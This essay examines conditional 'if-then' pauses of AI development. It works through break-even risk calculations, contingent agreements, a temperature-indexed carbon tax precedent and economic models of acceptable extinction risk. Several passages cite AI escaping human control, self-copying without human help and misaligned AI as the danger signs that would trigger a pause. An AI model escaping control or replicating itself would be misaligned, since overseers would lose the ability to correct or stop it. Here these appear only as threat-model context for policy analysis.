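# Pausing AI only if danger signs appear: can a conditional rule reconcile those who favor speed and those who favor caution?

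## What is a conditional pause, and which views is it meant to reconcile?

A conditional pause is a rule that AI developers or governments adopt in advance. It lets companies keep building more capable AI systems unless a specified danger sign appears, in which case they must stop or slow down. The idea comes from a dispute about how fast AI should advance. Some people want powerful AI soon, for the medicine and wealth they expect from it. Others fear that a sufficiently capable system could escape human control, or help someone build a weapon, and cause an irreversible catastrophe. Supporters hope that people in both groups could agree to the same rule while still disagreeing about what will happen.

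### The parts of the rule

A complete rule has four parts. The *starting rule* defines what developers may do before any evidence arrives. The *trigger* consists of a *danger sign*, which is an observable event or measurement that counts as evidence of serious risk, and the threshold at which the pause begins. The *response* is what developers must then do, from withholding one product to halting all work on stronger models. The *restart condition* is what someone must show before work resumes.

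Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, worked through an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The danger sign is an AI model whose advice would give a malicious novice a substantial chance of making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. While models lack this ability, developers need to do little more than test for it. Once a model has it, the developer may release the model only in ways that reliably keep a determined user from extracting the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both may neither release nor keep the model. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development earlier, when tests suggest that the ability is close. Development may resume once both protections are in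 place. He calls such rules "if-then commitments". By the time the primer was published, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published similar policies.

A policy that starts with a prohibition is very different from a conditional pause. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reproduces the text, which more than 50,000 people had signed. The prohibition would last until there was both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. This proposal has a restart condition but needs no danger sign, because developers hold back from the first day. If the evidence never becomes clear either way, developers can continue under a conditional pause but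 not under the prohibition.

People who agree on what should trigger a pause can still disagree about when work should restart. *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023) described the pause that would follow if everyone shared Karnofsky's view of the risks. Work would resume once it was clear how to advance somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would stop again before the risk rose above that level. Karnofsky thought it plausible that this cycle of small advances and pauses should last for decades, which is more than someone who supports a pause of a few months has agreed to.

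### The alternatives

In September 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate about pausing AI. Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* that participants could not agree on what "pause" meant. One participant, writing under the pseudonym AnonResearcherAtMajorAILab, sorted the possible policies into five types.

| Policy | What developers may do | What stops them |
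|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Build as fast as they can, testing for safety only where tests cause no delay | Nothing |
| Iterative deployment | Release systems, watch for harm, then repair or withdraw them | Significant harm from a system already in use |
| Conditional pause | Improve systems until one reaches a set level of risk on standard tests | The test result, until the developer shows that the harm will not follow |
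| Unconditional temporary pause | Train only models that need less than a fixed amount of computing power | The limit itself, whatever the tests show |
| Permanent pause | No work toward general AI, including research on training methods and better chips | A standing ban |

The anonymous researcher thought that developing AI at full speed would drastically raise the risk of human extinction or something comparable. They considered iterative deployment better because developers could notice problems while these were still small. Under a conditional pause, developers go further by acting on a test result before any harm occurs. In the researcher's example, the test covers the tasks an AI system would need to do to copy itself and keep running without human help, and developers would pause when a model could do 80% of them with 80% reliability. The researcher thought some versions of a permanent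 pause would be the best outcome, assuming worldwide cooperation, but set them aside as unrealistic.

The remaining choice is between a conditional pause and an unconditional temporary one. The anonymous researcher preferred the conditional kind partly because safety researchers learn more from powerful models than from weak ones, so a pause does more good when it comes late. Alexander describes the same reasoning under the name "surgical pause", which means stopping just before AI becomes dangerous, for about as long as the careful developers' lead over their rivals allows. But developers may not know when that moment is near, and the danger sign is meant to tell them.

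The researcher's other main reason was political. Almost anyone can accept that nobody should build a very dangerous AI system, but people disagree about when a future system counts as plausibly very dangerous. An unconditional pause treats every system above the present state of the art as plausibly very dangerous. The researcher expected opposition to shrink as the condition for pausing moved closer to evident harm. A conditional rule also doesn't require anyone to give up something they are already doing.

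The researcher answered the worry that a conditional pause might come too late by saying that a rule can use a very cautious trigger, such as a model passing ten or more tasks in an early test of self-copying. But a trigger that developers will soon reach resembles an unconditional pause, and would probably lose some of the same supporters that an unconditional pause would. In the same post, the researcher gave weight to two objections that apply to most pauses. Chips and methods may keep improving while large projects stand still, so that progress leaps ahead when the pause ends (the "overhang" objection), and less careful competitors can use the time to catch up. The researcher judged both to be less bad than continuing with a model that looked as if it could be very dangerous.

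### From 2023 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute published its first open letter on the subject in March 2023, asking for a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. The online debate followed in September 2023, Karnofsky's primer in September 2024, and the call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025. In February 2026 the philosopher Nick Bostrom released a paper on the best timing for superintelligence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* appeared on June 4, 2026, according to Scientific American. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September.

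### Two sides and two moral views

Some people want AI developed quickly because they value the early benefits highly, think the risk is small, or both. Others want it slowed because they give great weight to the long future, think the risk is large, or both. Each side therefore includes people with different reasons, some based on moral views and others on predictions about risk.

One moral argument for speed starts from the *person-affecting view*, which holds that outcomes matter only through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, so failing to create future people is no loss. Those people are growing old and falling ill, and a late cure can't help the ones who have already died. Amodei, who does not argue from this view, gives the example of his father, who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Extinction would still be terrible on the person-affecting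 view because it would kill everyone alive, but the absence of future generations would not add to the loss.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a person has 40 years left to live, but would have 400 if superintelligence arrived safely and cured aging. Building it gives that person more expected years of life than never building it as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 90%, because a 10% chance of 400 years equals 40 expected years.

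A pause ends, though, so "never" is the wrong comparison. In the fuller abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom reports that under many assumptions the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. So even a strict person-affecting view leaves room for some delay, provided it is short and makes the technology safer. Answering readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom declined to call this view correct or to endorse it all things considered. The paper does not analyze timing from the standpoint of minimizing extinction risk.

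On the *longtermist view*, effects on the very long future, including on people who may never exist, matter most or very much. If humanity could last another million years, a ten-year delay would lose one part in 100,000 of that future. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than one in 100,000. Longtermists therefore tend to favor patience, as long as they think waiting reduces the total risk. It may not, because a world without AI faces other dangers. Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, and the chance that a world without AI would be dead or in steep decline within a century at more than 50%, with engineered pandemics as the most likely cause. Alexander concluded from these figures that short, carefully designed pauses could improve the odds with AI a good deal without adding much to the other dangers.

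### Break-even risk

No special moral view is necessary to reach either pace. Let safe progress be worth 100, a catastrophe 0 and a pause 80, where the 80 allows for the benefits that come late and for any danger that remains afterward. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, going ahead is worth 100 × (1 − *p*) on average, and the two choices are equal when

100 × (1 − *p*) = 80, so *p* = 20%.

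This is the *break-even risk*, the probability of catastrophe at which a given party is indifferent between going ahead and pausing. This party should pause if the risk is above 20% and go ahead if it is below.

Two people may accept all three values and hold the same opinions about future generations, yet disagree about pausing because they estimate the risk differently. One thinks the risk is 5%, so going ahead is worth 95, more than the pause. The other thinks it is 50%, so going ahead is worth 50, less than the pause.

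People in the public debate differ in this way. Karnofsky put the probability of a world run by misaligned AI (AI pursuing aims that its makers did not intend), or something similarly bad, at between 10% and 90% if developers built the technology soon and kept to their 2023 course. He would have paused at once if everyone had shared that assessment. In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose argued against pausing because efforts to make AI systems behave as intended seemed to be going fairly well, and a pause would push the work toward less careful laboratories. Karnofsky also listed beliefs that lead people to resist an immediate pause. Some find the dangers far-fetched. Others expect researchers to handle them in time, with help from more capable models. A third group thinks the risk is real but fairly small, and cares more that the United States stays ahead of other countries. All of these are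 predictions, except for the weight the last group gives to national advantage.

Moral views affect the same calculation by changing the value assigned to the pause. A person who counts the lives lost to delay might lower it from 80 to 40, which raises the break-even risk to 60%. A longtermist who thinks a few years hardly matter might raise it to 99, which lowers the break-even risk to 1%. Someone may therefore want to go faster because they think the risk is low or because they think delay does great harm, and we can't tell which from that preference alone.

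### Waiting for evidence and waiting for rivals

The term "conditional pause" covers two kinds of promise. A developer can promise to stop if tests reveal a danger (an *evidence condition*) or if its competitors stop (a *reciprocity condition*). Companies and politicians often attach the second condition, which can lead to the opposite action from the first.

On December 6, 2026, Amodei said that the American AI industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but said the idea was worth pursuing, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, adds that the freeze would have to be verifiable. This condition is purely about reciprocity, so no finding about any AI system would satisfy it.

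In September Amodei had combined the two. *We Must Pace the Frontier* opens with evidence that changed Amodei's mind, including signs that AI was speeding up its own development. It then sets out three steps. Anthropic commits to only the first by itself, which is to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. The others depend on rival companies and foreign governments. Amodei also distinguishes "pacing" from a halt to training. Anthropic had mixed the conditions in June, when it said it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The company added that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but it proposed no trigger.

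There are serious reasons for wanting a pause to be reciprocal. Anthropic argues that one laboratory stopping alone would mainly change who leads. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the game theory term for this situation, in which all the players might be better off if everyone slowed down, but each has a reason to keep going whatever the others do.

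Still, a reciprocity condition changes when a developer must pause. Under an evidence condition alone, a developer stops when the danger sign appears, even if its rivals continue. Under a reciprocity condition alone, it stops when its rivals do and continues when they don't, whether or not the sign has appeared. A rule that requires both produces a pause less often than either would alone. If the sign has a 50% chance of appearing and the rivals have an independent 10% chance of agreeing to stop, the chance of a pause is 5%. The two are probably related, since evidence that frightens one government may frighten another, and the chance of a pause under both conditions depends heavily on how closely they are related.

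*Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for joining the two, would use tests for dangerous capabilities to coordinate pauses among leading developers. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This is strong support in principle for basing a pause on evidence, though the sample was small and "sufficiently" was left undefined. The survey statement made no exception for a laboratory whose competitors continue development. Such an exception would matter a great deal to those who favor caution, because developers could then be free to continue even after the tests had correctly detected a danger sign.

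## Why might both sides accept the same conditional rule?

### Agreements that depend on what happens

Negotiators often fail to make a deal because they expect different things to happen. They can sometimes solve this problem with a *contingent agreement*, whose terms depend on a future event. *Six Habits of Merely Effective Negotiators*, a 2001 article in Harvard Business Review, describes an entrepreneur who wants to sell a fast-growing company to a buyer who doubts that the growth will last. They can't agree on a fixed price, but the buyer can pay a set amount now and more later if the company does well, which negotiators call an "earn-out".

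Suppose the seller of a company wants at least $9 million and the buyer will pay at most $7.5 million. They settle on $6 million now and another $4 million if profits reach a target. The seller thinks the company has a 90% chance of reaching it, and so expects to receive $9.6 million on average. The buyer puts the chance at 25%, and so expects to pay $7 million. Both can accept these terms without agreeing about the company's future.

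A contingent offer can also expose a bluff. *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can’t Agree on What Will Happen*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, gives the example of a builder who promises to finish a new room in two months and a homeowner who doubts it. The homeowner can offer a 5% bonus for finishing on time and demand a 5% penalty for finishing late. A builder who meant the promise should be happy with those terms.

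People who think AI is safe see little chance that a danger sign will appear, so they expect to give up little by promising to pause if one does. People who think AI is dangerous consider a pause more likely, so they value the promise more.

A known weakness of contingent agreements is that one party may have better information than the other. The homeowner may be offering a bonus to a builder who already knows that the job will take six weeks. In *Don't Bet on It*, Geanakoplos and Sebenius (1982) modeled two people whose beliefs differ only because each has private information. Discussing whether a bet is acceptable then reveals so much of that information that the bet stops being acceptable. An AI company that has privately tested its next model has this kind of advantage over a government that has not, and the government might wonder why the company agreed to a trigger so readily. But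 much of the public dispute about AI doesn't come from private information. People who have read the same published evidence still disagree, and they can continue to disagree after a long discussion of the terms.

### A carbon tax that follows the temperature

The closest precedent comes from climate policy. In *Calling the Carbon Bluff* (2007), Ross McKitrick proposed a carbon tax whose rate would rise and fall with measured temperature. McKitrick, a Canadian economist, doubted that global warming was a serious problem. He wanted a policy that both other doubters and people who feared a catastrophe could support.

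He chose the temperature of the tropical troposphere, the air up to about 15 kilometers above the tropics. Climate models predicted that greenhouse gases would warm this region earlier and more strongly than the surface, and that other causes of warming would not produce the same pattern. Satellites and weather balloons already measured it daily. The formula was

tax in US dollars per tonne = 20 × average temperature anomaly over the past three years, in °C,

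where the anomaly is the departure from the 1979–1998 average. Two research teams analyzed the satellite data, and in May 2007 their three-year figures were 0.18 and 0.29 degrees. The mean of the two is 0.235, which gives a starting tax of $4.70. This was close to the middle of the published estimates of the damage that a tonne of emissions does. The government would return all the revenue by cutting other taxes, and would set no cap on emissions.

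People who disagreed about future warming could all support the tax formula, because each could believe it would produce the policy they already wanted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, expected the tropical troposphere to warm by between 0.2 and 1.2 degrees per decade. Someone who trusted that forecast would expect the tax to rise by $4 to $24 per decade, and at the upper end to pass $200 by 2100. A skeptic could reply that the measured temperature had risen by only 0.08 degrees in the previous ten years, a rate that would add $1.60 per decade. Skeptics who expected the planet to cool thought the tax would fall to zero.

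McKitrick conceded that a tax of about $5 would hardly reduce emissions. He argued that it could still affect investment, because a company planning a pulp mill cares about the tax rate ten or twenty years ahead. If investors believed the alarming forecasts, they would start avoiding carbon immediately. The regulator could therefore "call everyone's bluff at once", and only people who had misrepresented their beliefs would lose.

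McKitrick later argued, in *A simple state-contingent pricing rule for complex intertemporal externalities* (2011), that a measured temperature contains information about the best price for emissions, so a simple formula can come close to that price before anyone resolves all the uncertainties. In *An Evidence-Based Approach to Pricing CO2 Emissions* (2013), he raised the suggested starting rate to about $10 and endorsed a colleague's proposal for a market in future tax rates. A scientist who foresaw rapid warming could buy contracts while they were cheap, and the market price would reflect what informed people expected.

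### Who has to wait

Robert Murphy, another economist, criticized the plan in January 2010 on MasterResource, a free-market energy blog. He argued that the tax had to start low to win over the skeptics, so people who feared a catastrophe would insist that it jump at the first sign of warming. Otherwise it would stay too low for too long. But temperatures also fluctuate naturally. If the rate rose steeply, a brief warm spell could push the tax high enough to do a lot of needless economic damage. And if natural cooling hid the real trend for five years, the tax would stay far too low while emissions continued. Murphy also doubted that politicians would cut the tax after a cool period, once they had come to rely on the revenue.

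McKitrick answered in the comments that averaging the temperature over one to three years would remove most of the noise. He added that no policy can use information before it exists, and that other policies did not respond to new information at all.

Murphy (2010), in *When Murphy Debates McKitrick, the Temperature Rises*, then sharpened the objection by reversing the plan. The tax would start at $100 a ton and fall whenever temperatures fell behind the IPCC's forecasts. This version uses the same kind of evidence, and a skeptic who sincerely expects little warming should expect the tax to fall. Yet skeptics would surely object to paying $100 in the meantime. Likewise, someone who fears a catastrophe can refuse the $4.70 version without being insincere, because it requires them to "sacrifice their view on the front end".

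McKitrick's own comments support Murphy on this point. He described his tax to Murphy as a "near approximation to doing nothing", since he expected the rate to start low and then taper off. In 2007 he had written that the optimal carbon tax was zero. He was right that a regulator can't act on next year's temperatures, but the regulator must still pick this year's rate, and the formula works with any starting rate. He made a similar assumption when the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt objected that no temperature record was good enough to base a tax on. McKitrick replied on MasterResource that governments should then improve the records before imposing any policy, which would leave emissions untaxed while the records were poor.

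The same choice arises with AI. A conditional pause, as usually proposed, starts where McKitrick's tax starts. Developers go ahead, and anyone who thinks the risk is high must live with it until the danger sign appears. The Future of Life Institute's proposed prohibition, under which developers stop first, is closer to Murphy's mirror image.

The starting rule probably matters more for AI than it did for the carbon tax. If the tax stayed too low for five years, a government could partly make up for it with a higher rate afterward. But nobody could make up for an AI catastrophe that happened while the tests were still inconclusive, and later progress couldn't bring back people who died during an unnecessary pause.

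### The bargain in numbers

Suppose again that safe progress is worth 100, a catastrophe 0 and a pause 80. Two parties accept these values, but one puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and the other at 40%. They also agree that the danger sign appears in 80% of the cases in which AI is dangerous (the hit rate) and in 10% of the cases in which AI is safe (the false-alarm rate). Assume for now that the result arrives before any catastrophe can happen and that getting it doesn't lower any of these values.

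If AI is dangerous, the conditional rule leads to a pause 80% of the time and to a catastrophe 20% of the time, so it is worth

80% × 80 + 20% × 0 = 64.

If AI is safe, the rule leads to a needless pause 10% of the time and to safe progress 90% of the time, so it is worth

10% × 80 + 90% × 100 = 98.

A party that puts the risk at 5% weights these two results by their probabilities, which gives 5% × 64 + 95% × 98 = 96.3. The table gives the same calculation for parties that put the risk at 40% and 70%.

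| Estimated risk of catastrophe | Go ahead | Pause now | Conditional rule | Chance that the sign appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 80 | **96.3** | 13.5% |
| 40% | 60 | 80 | **84.4** | 38% |
| 70% | 30 | **80** | 74.2 | 59% |

The parties at 5% and 40% would choose opposite policies if they had to decide today, but each does better under the conditional rule than under its own choice.

Let *p* be a person's estimate of the risk. The rule is worth 98 − 34*p*. It beats going ahead, which is worth 100 − 100*p*, when *p* is above about 3%. It beats an immediate pause, which is worth 80, when *p* is below about 53%. The rule is therefore the best of the three policies for anyone whose estimate is between about 3% and 53%. This wide range includes people who would strongly disagree about AI.

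People inside this range would act differently depending on the result. The break-even risk in this example is 20%. If the sign appears, the party at 5% should raise its estimate to about 30% and will then want to pause. If the sign does not appear, the party at 40% should lower its estimate to about 13% and will then want to go ahead. The test is of no use to someone at 1%, who would still want to go ahead after seeing the sign, or to someone at 70%, who would still want a pause if the sign did not appear.

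The range is wider when the sign is more informative. Suppose the sign appeared in 50% of dangerous cases and 40% of safe ones. The rule would then be the best policy only for people who put the probability of danger between about 17% and 23%, and the parties who put it at 5% and 40% would both reject the rule.

These figures also illustrate Murphy's objection if we drop the assumption that a result always arrives. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the tests never give a clear answer, whether or not AI is dangerous. The starting rule then decides what happens in those cases. If developers may go ahead until someone shows danger, the conditional rule is worth 95.9 to the party at 5%, still better than the 95 from simply going ahead. But it is worth only 77.1 to the party at 40%, who refuses it because an immediate pause is worth 80.

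If developers must instead wait until someone shows that going ahead is safe, the parties switch positions. The party at 40% values this version at 83.1 and accepts. The party at 5% values it at 91.4 and refuses, because it could get 95 by going ahead. With this much ambiguity, neither starting rule satisfies both parties. The version that starts with development satisfies both only if the chance of an unclear result is below about 18%, and the version that starts with a pause only if it is below about 8%. A bargain that seems acceptable to both parties can therefore fail because the tests are vague, even when they agree about everything else.

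### Does each side expect to be proved right?

The example shows that a common explanation for the appeal of conditional rules is partly wrong. Supporters often say that each side accepts such a rule because it expects to be proved right: optimists expect no pause, and pessimists expect one. McKitrick argued for his tax in much this way.

The party at 40% thinks there is only a 38% chance that the sign will appear, but it accepts the rule because the rule would stop developers in most of the cases where stopping matters. The party at 70% puts the chance of the sign at 59% and still prefers to pause at once. It estimates a 14% chance that AI is dangerous and the test misses it, and a 27% chance that AI is safe and the test correctly lets it proceed. Relative to pausing, a missed danger loses 80 and safe progress gains only 20, so the party at 70% thinks the rule is worse than an immediate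 pause.

With these figures, nobody who expects the sign to appear would choose the rule over an immediate pause. A person has to put the risk above about 57% to think the sign is more likely than not, but anyone above about 53% already prefers to pause immediately. People that confident of danger see no reason to wait for a test that might fail. People who are very confident that AI is safe also reject the rule. Someone who puts the risk at 1%, for example, thinks the losses from false alarms would exceed what the test could save.

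But a party can only choose among the options it has. *Six Habits of Merely Effective Negotiators* notes that any acceptable deal must leave each party better off than its "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", meaning what it would get if the talks failed. If the party at 70% cannot bring about an immediate pause, its alternative is that developers go ahead, which it values at 30. The conditional rule, at 74.2, is much better. A company at 1% might likewise accept the rule if it feared that a government would otherwise impose a full stop.

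Since developers are now going ahead, failed talks will usually leave the side that favors caution with the outcome it likes least. That side has much more to gain from a conditional rule. Compared with going ahead, the party at 40% gains 24.4 and the party at 5% gains 1.3. A small cost of testing, or a slightly higher false-alarm rate, could remove the optimist's 1.3 gain, and so its reason to sign.

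The slogan is correct in another sense of "vindication". Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, studied two people who hold different beliefs, know they disagree, and agree on how a piece of evidence relates to the truth. They proved that, under certain conditions, each person expects the evidence to move the other's estimate toward their own, on average. These conditions always hold when there are only two possibilities, such as dangerous and safe. The more informative the evidence, the larger the shift each person expects.

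In the example, the party at 5% thinks the danger sign probably won't appear, so it expects the other party's estimate to fall from 40% to about 23% on average. The party at 40% expects the first party's estimate to rise from 5% to about 12% on average. Neither expects its own estimate to rise or fall on average, because if it did, it should already have changed that estimate.

Both parties also expect the test to reduce their disagreement, as Kartik and colleagues show that such people must. This is only true on average, and a particular result can increase the disagreement. If the sign appears, the estimates rise to about 30% and 84%, and the gap between them grows from 35 percentage points to about 55. Both parties now want to pause despite disagreeing more about how dangerous AI is, because both estimates are above 20%.

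This requires people to agree on the terms before they know the result. The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Report* on agreements about advanced AI notes that the prospect of radical change gives people a reason to make agreements early, but also makes the agreements harder to write, since nobody knows what the change will involve. Estimates also change while people negotiate. If the party at 40% reads worrying research and moves to 55%, or the party at 5% reads something reassuring and moves to 2%, the rule is no longer that party's first choice.

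### Is agreement for opposite reasons worth anything?

Even if both sides accept the rule, some philosophers and economists would say that their agreement proves little. Economists commonly assume that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too, which they call the Pareto principle. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) objected to applying the principle when people share a preference for different reasons, which he called "spurious unanimity". An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

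Mongin argues that a government needs some reason to think one option is better, beyond the fact that people prefer it. All the residents of a town may want a bridge, for example, without having thought about how it will redirect trade. So the government has to look at why people hold their preferences. If one person supports a plan because an event is likely, and another supports it because the event is unlikely, the government can't rely on both reasons. Mongin assumes that everyone involved is rational and can explain their view, but the explanations still conflict.

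The objection seems to apply to a conditional pause. One party signs partly because it thinks a pause is unlikely, while the other gives much more weight to the chance that one will be needed. At least one of them is wrong about the risk, so why should a government be impressed that both signed?

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a way to separate deals of this kind from better ones. Its example of a bad deal is a bet on the price of oil. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks the chance is one third, and each stakes a dollar. Both expect to profit, but only because they disagree, and no single belief about the oil price would make the bet attractive to both.

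Their example of a good case is a start-up company. Agnes thinks her idea has a 90% chance of earning $10 million, but she does not want to risk the $1 million it needs. Barry, an investor, puts the chance at only 30%. He supplies the money in return for half the profit. Here too the two people disagree, but the deal does not depend on their disagreement. Both would still want it if they agreed that the chance was 30%, 90%, or anything in between, because it moves the risk from Agnes, who dislikes it, to Barry, who doesn't mind it.

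Gilboa and colleagues therefore add a condition to the Pareto principle. Everyone must prefer the new option, and there must be some single belief that would lead them all to prefer it if they shared it. The conditional pause easily meets this requirement, since both parties would want the rule if they shared any estimate of the risk between 3% and 53%, such as 20%.

However, the condition is a weak test in this example because the parties assign the same values to every outcome, so any belief that convinces one of them convinces the other. Gilboa and colleagues mention a stricter alternative, which requires the option to be better for each person according to everyone's beliefs. The conditional pause meets this requirement too. It is worth 96.3 at a risk of 5% and 84.4 at a risk of 40%, in both cases more than either going ahead or pausing, so each party could adopt the other's estimate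 and still want the rule.

Both parties might also accept a rule that paused AI development if oil rose above $100 a barrel. If the party at 5% puts the chance of that at one third and the party at 40% puts it at two thirds, they value the rule at 90 and about 73 respectively. Tossing a coin between going ahead and pausing would give them 87.5 and 70, so the rule could serve as a compromise. But they prefer it to the coin only because they disagree about oil. By their own estimates, each would do better with the simple policy it already favored.

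Unlike the oil price, the danger sign is related to the danger, so a rule based on it stops development more often when AI is dangerous than when it is safe. Even someone with no opponent to bargain with would choose the rule at any estimate of the risk between 3% and 53%. In this example, the rule also beats the coin toss at every estimate from 0% to 100%. So a government can adopt the rule without deciding which party is right, as long as it thinks the risk is between 3% and 53%.

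The parties do have to agree about the test, though, and Mongin's worry remains serious here. Suppose the party at 5% thinks the test has the same 80% hit rate as before but gives false alarms in only 1% of safe cases. The party at 40% thinks the sign would appear in 95% of dangerous cases and 60% of safe ones. Both would sign, but the first party thinks the chance of a pause is about 5%, while the second thinks it is 74%.

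Here each side expects the outcome it wants, as in the slogan, but this makes the agreement weaker, because at least one side is badly wrong about how the test works. If the party at 5% learned that the other's view of the test was correct, it would value the rule at 87.4 and would prefer to go ahead. Once the test started giving alarms, it would soon find this out, and would have good reason to say that it had never agreed to such a sensitive trigger.

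## Is the disagreement about values or about the size of the risk?

The two parties in the example disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, but they agree about how good or bad each outcome would be. Many people who argue about AI disagree about both, and a conditional rule that suits people with different predictions may not suit people with different values.

### Two numbers for each party

Whether someone wants to pause AI depends on their estimate of the risk and on their break-even risk, which their values determine. A person who puts the risk at 3% and has a break-even risk of 1% wants to pause. A person who puts it at 30% but has a break-even risk of 40% wants to go ahead, despite thinking AI is ten times as dangerous as the first person does.

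Values and beliefs are hard to separate completely, because how much someone values a pause depends partly on what they expect it to lead to. Two people with the same morals will value it differently if one expects researchers to use the time well and the other expects careless rivals to catch up. To compare their values, we have to describe the same pause to both, including how long it lasts and how much danger remains afterward.

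### Break-even risks in Bostrom's two papers

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that lowering existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) by one percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by over 10 million years. By the paper's most conservative estimate, each second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. That loss alone would favor speed, but reducing the risk matters more because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last for years or decades.

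At that rate, a ten-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in 100 million. A pause that removed the danger completely would break even at a risk of one in 100 million. Nobody can estimate the risk from AI that precisely, so in practice a person with this view only needs to ask whether a pause would lower the total risk at all.

The same paper gives different advice to a utilitarian with a person-affecting view, who must weigh the risk that living people die of old age against the risk that they die in a catastrophe. Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts numbers on this choice. Its simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy minus the median age. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine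 could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 97.1%.

The highest acceptable risk is greater still if life also becomes better, and much lower if superintelligence adds only 20 years.

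| Life expectancy after a safe launch | Life is as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The moral view is the same in both rows, so the fall from 97% to 33% in the first column comes entirely from a difference in the prediction about medicine.

These figures also assume that the alternative is never launching superintelligence. If the alternative is a ten-year pause that makes it completely safe, Bostrom's death rates imply that about 22% of people now alive would die during the pause. Average life expectancy at the start of the pause would be about 1,099 years. An immediate launch with risk *x* gives 1,400 × (1 − *x*) years, so the break-even risk is about 21%. For a one-year pause, it is about 2.4%. Even someone who cares only about people now alive should therefore accept a one-year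 pause that removes a 5% risk.

The break-even risk also depends on age. For the ten-year pause, the same calculation puts it at about 63% for a person with ten years left to live and about 15% for a person with 60 years left. If both think the risk is 30%, the older one should want to launch and the younger one should want to wait, even though they share a moral view and differ only in what they personally stand to lose. Bostrom argues more generally that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off tends to favor speed.

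### How much wealth and longer life are worth

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for much higher incomes. The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number, γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being can never pass a certain ceiling.

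The ceiling on well-being limits how much risk is worth accepting. Jones starts with the finding that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption per person. With γ at 2, this means the present American standard of living provides 6 units of well-being a year, and no amount of wealth can provide more than 7. A person choosing between 6 units forever and a gamble on 7 should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death. Ordinary economic growth would deliver part of the gain anyway, which in Jones's model halves the acceptable risk to one in 14, or about 7%.

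Jones then calculated the highest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting for an AI that raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. In some versions, the AI also cuts the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. In others, it immediately makes everyone infinitely rich.

| γ | Faster growth | Faster growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
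| About 1 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth justifies hardly any more risk than fast growth does, but longer life justifies far more, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra income does. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar pattern when the danger builds up gradually. With γ above 1, society should tolerate very little existential risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

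Jones also considered people who give more weight to the future. If AI only brings wealth, the risk they should accept falls toward zero as that weight increases. If AI also halves the death rate, they should accept a risk of more than 90% in one version of the model. Jones is comparing AI now with no AI at all, so refusing it means shorter lives for every later generation. This result need not contradict *Astronomical Waste*, because a longtermist who can pause and launch later would give up only a few years of the benefits. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk has fallen as far as it can.

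The value of γ describes people's preferences, while the effect of AI on death rates is a prediction. With γ at 3, assuming that AI will lower death rates raises the acceptable risk from 1.9% to 26.5%. Two people could therefore agree about values and about the danger and still disagree about pausing, because only one of them expects AI to extend life.
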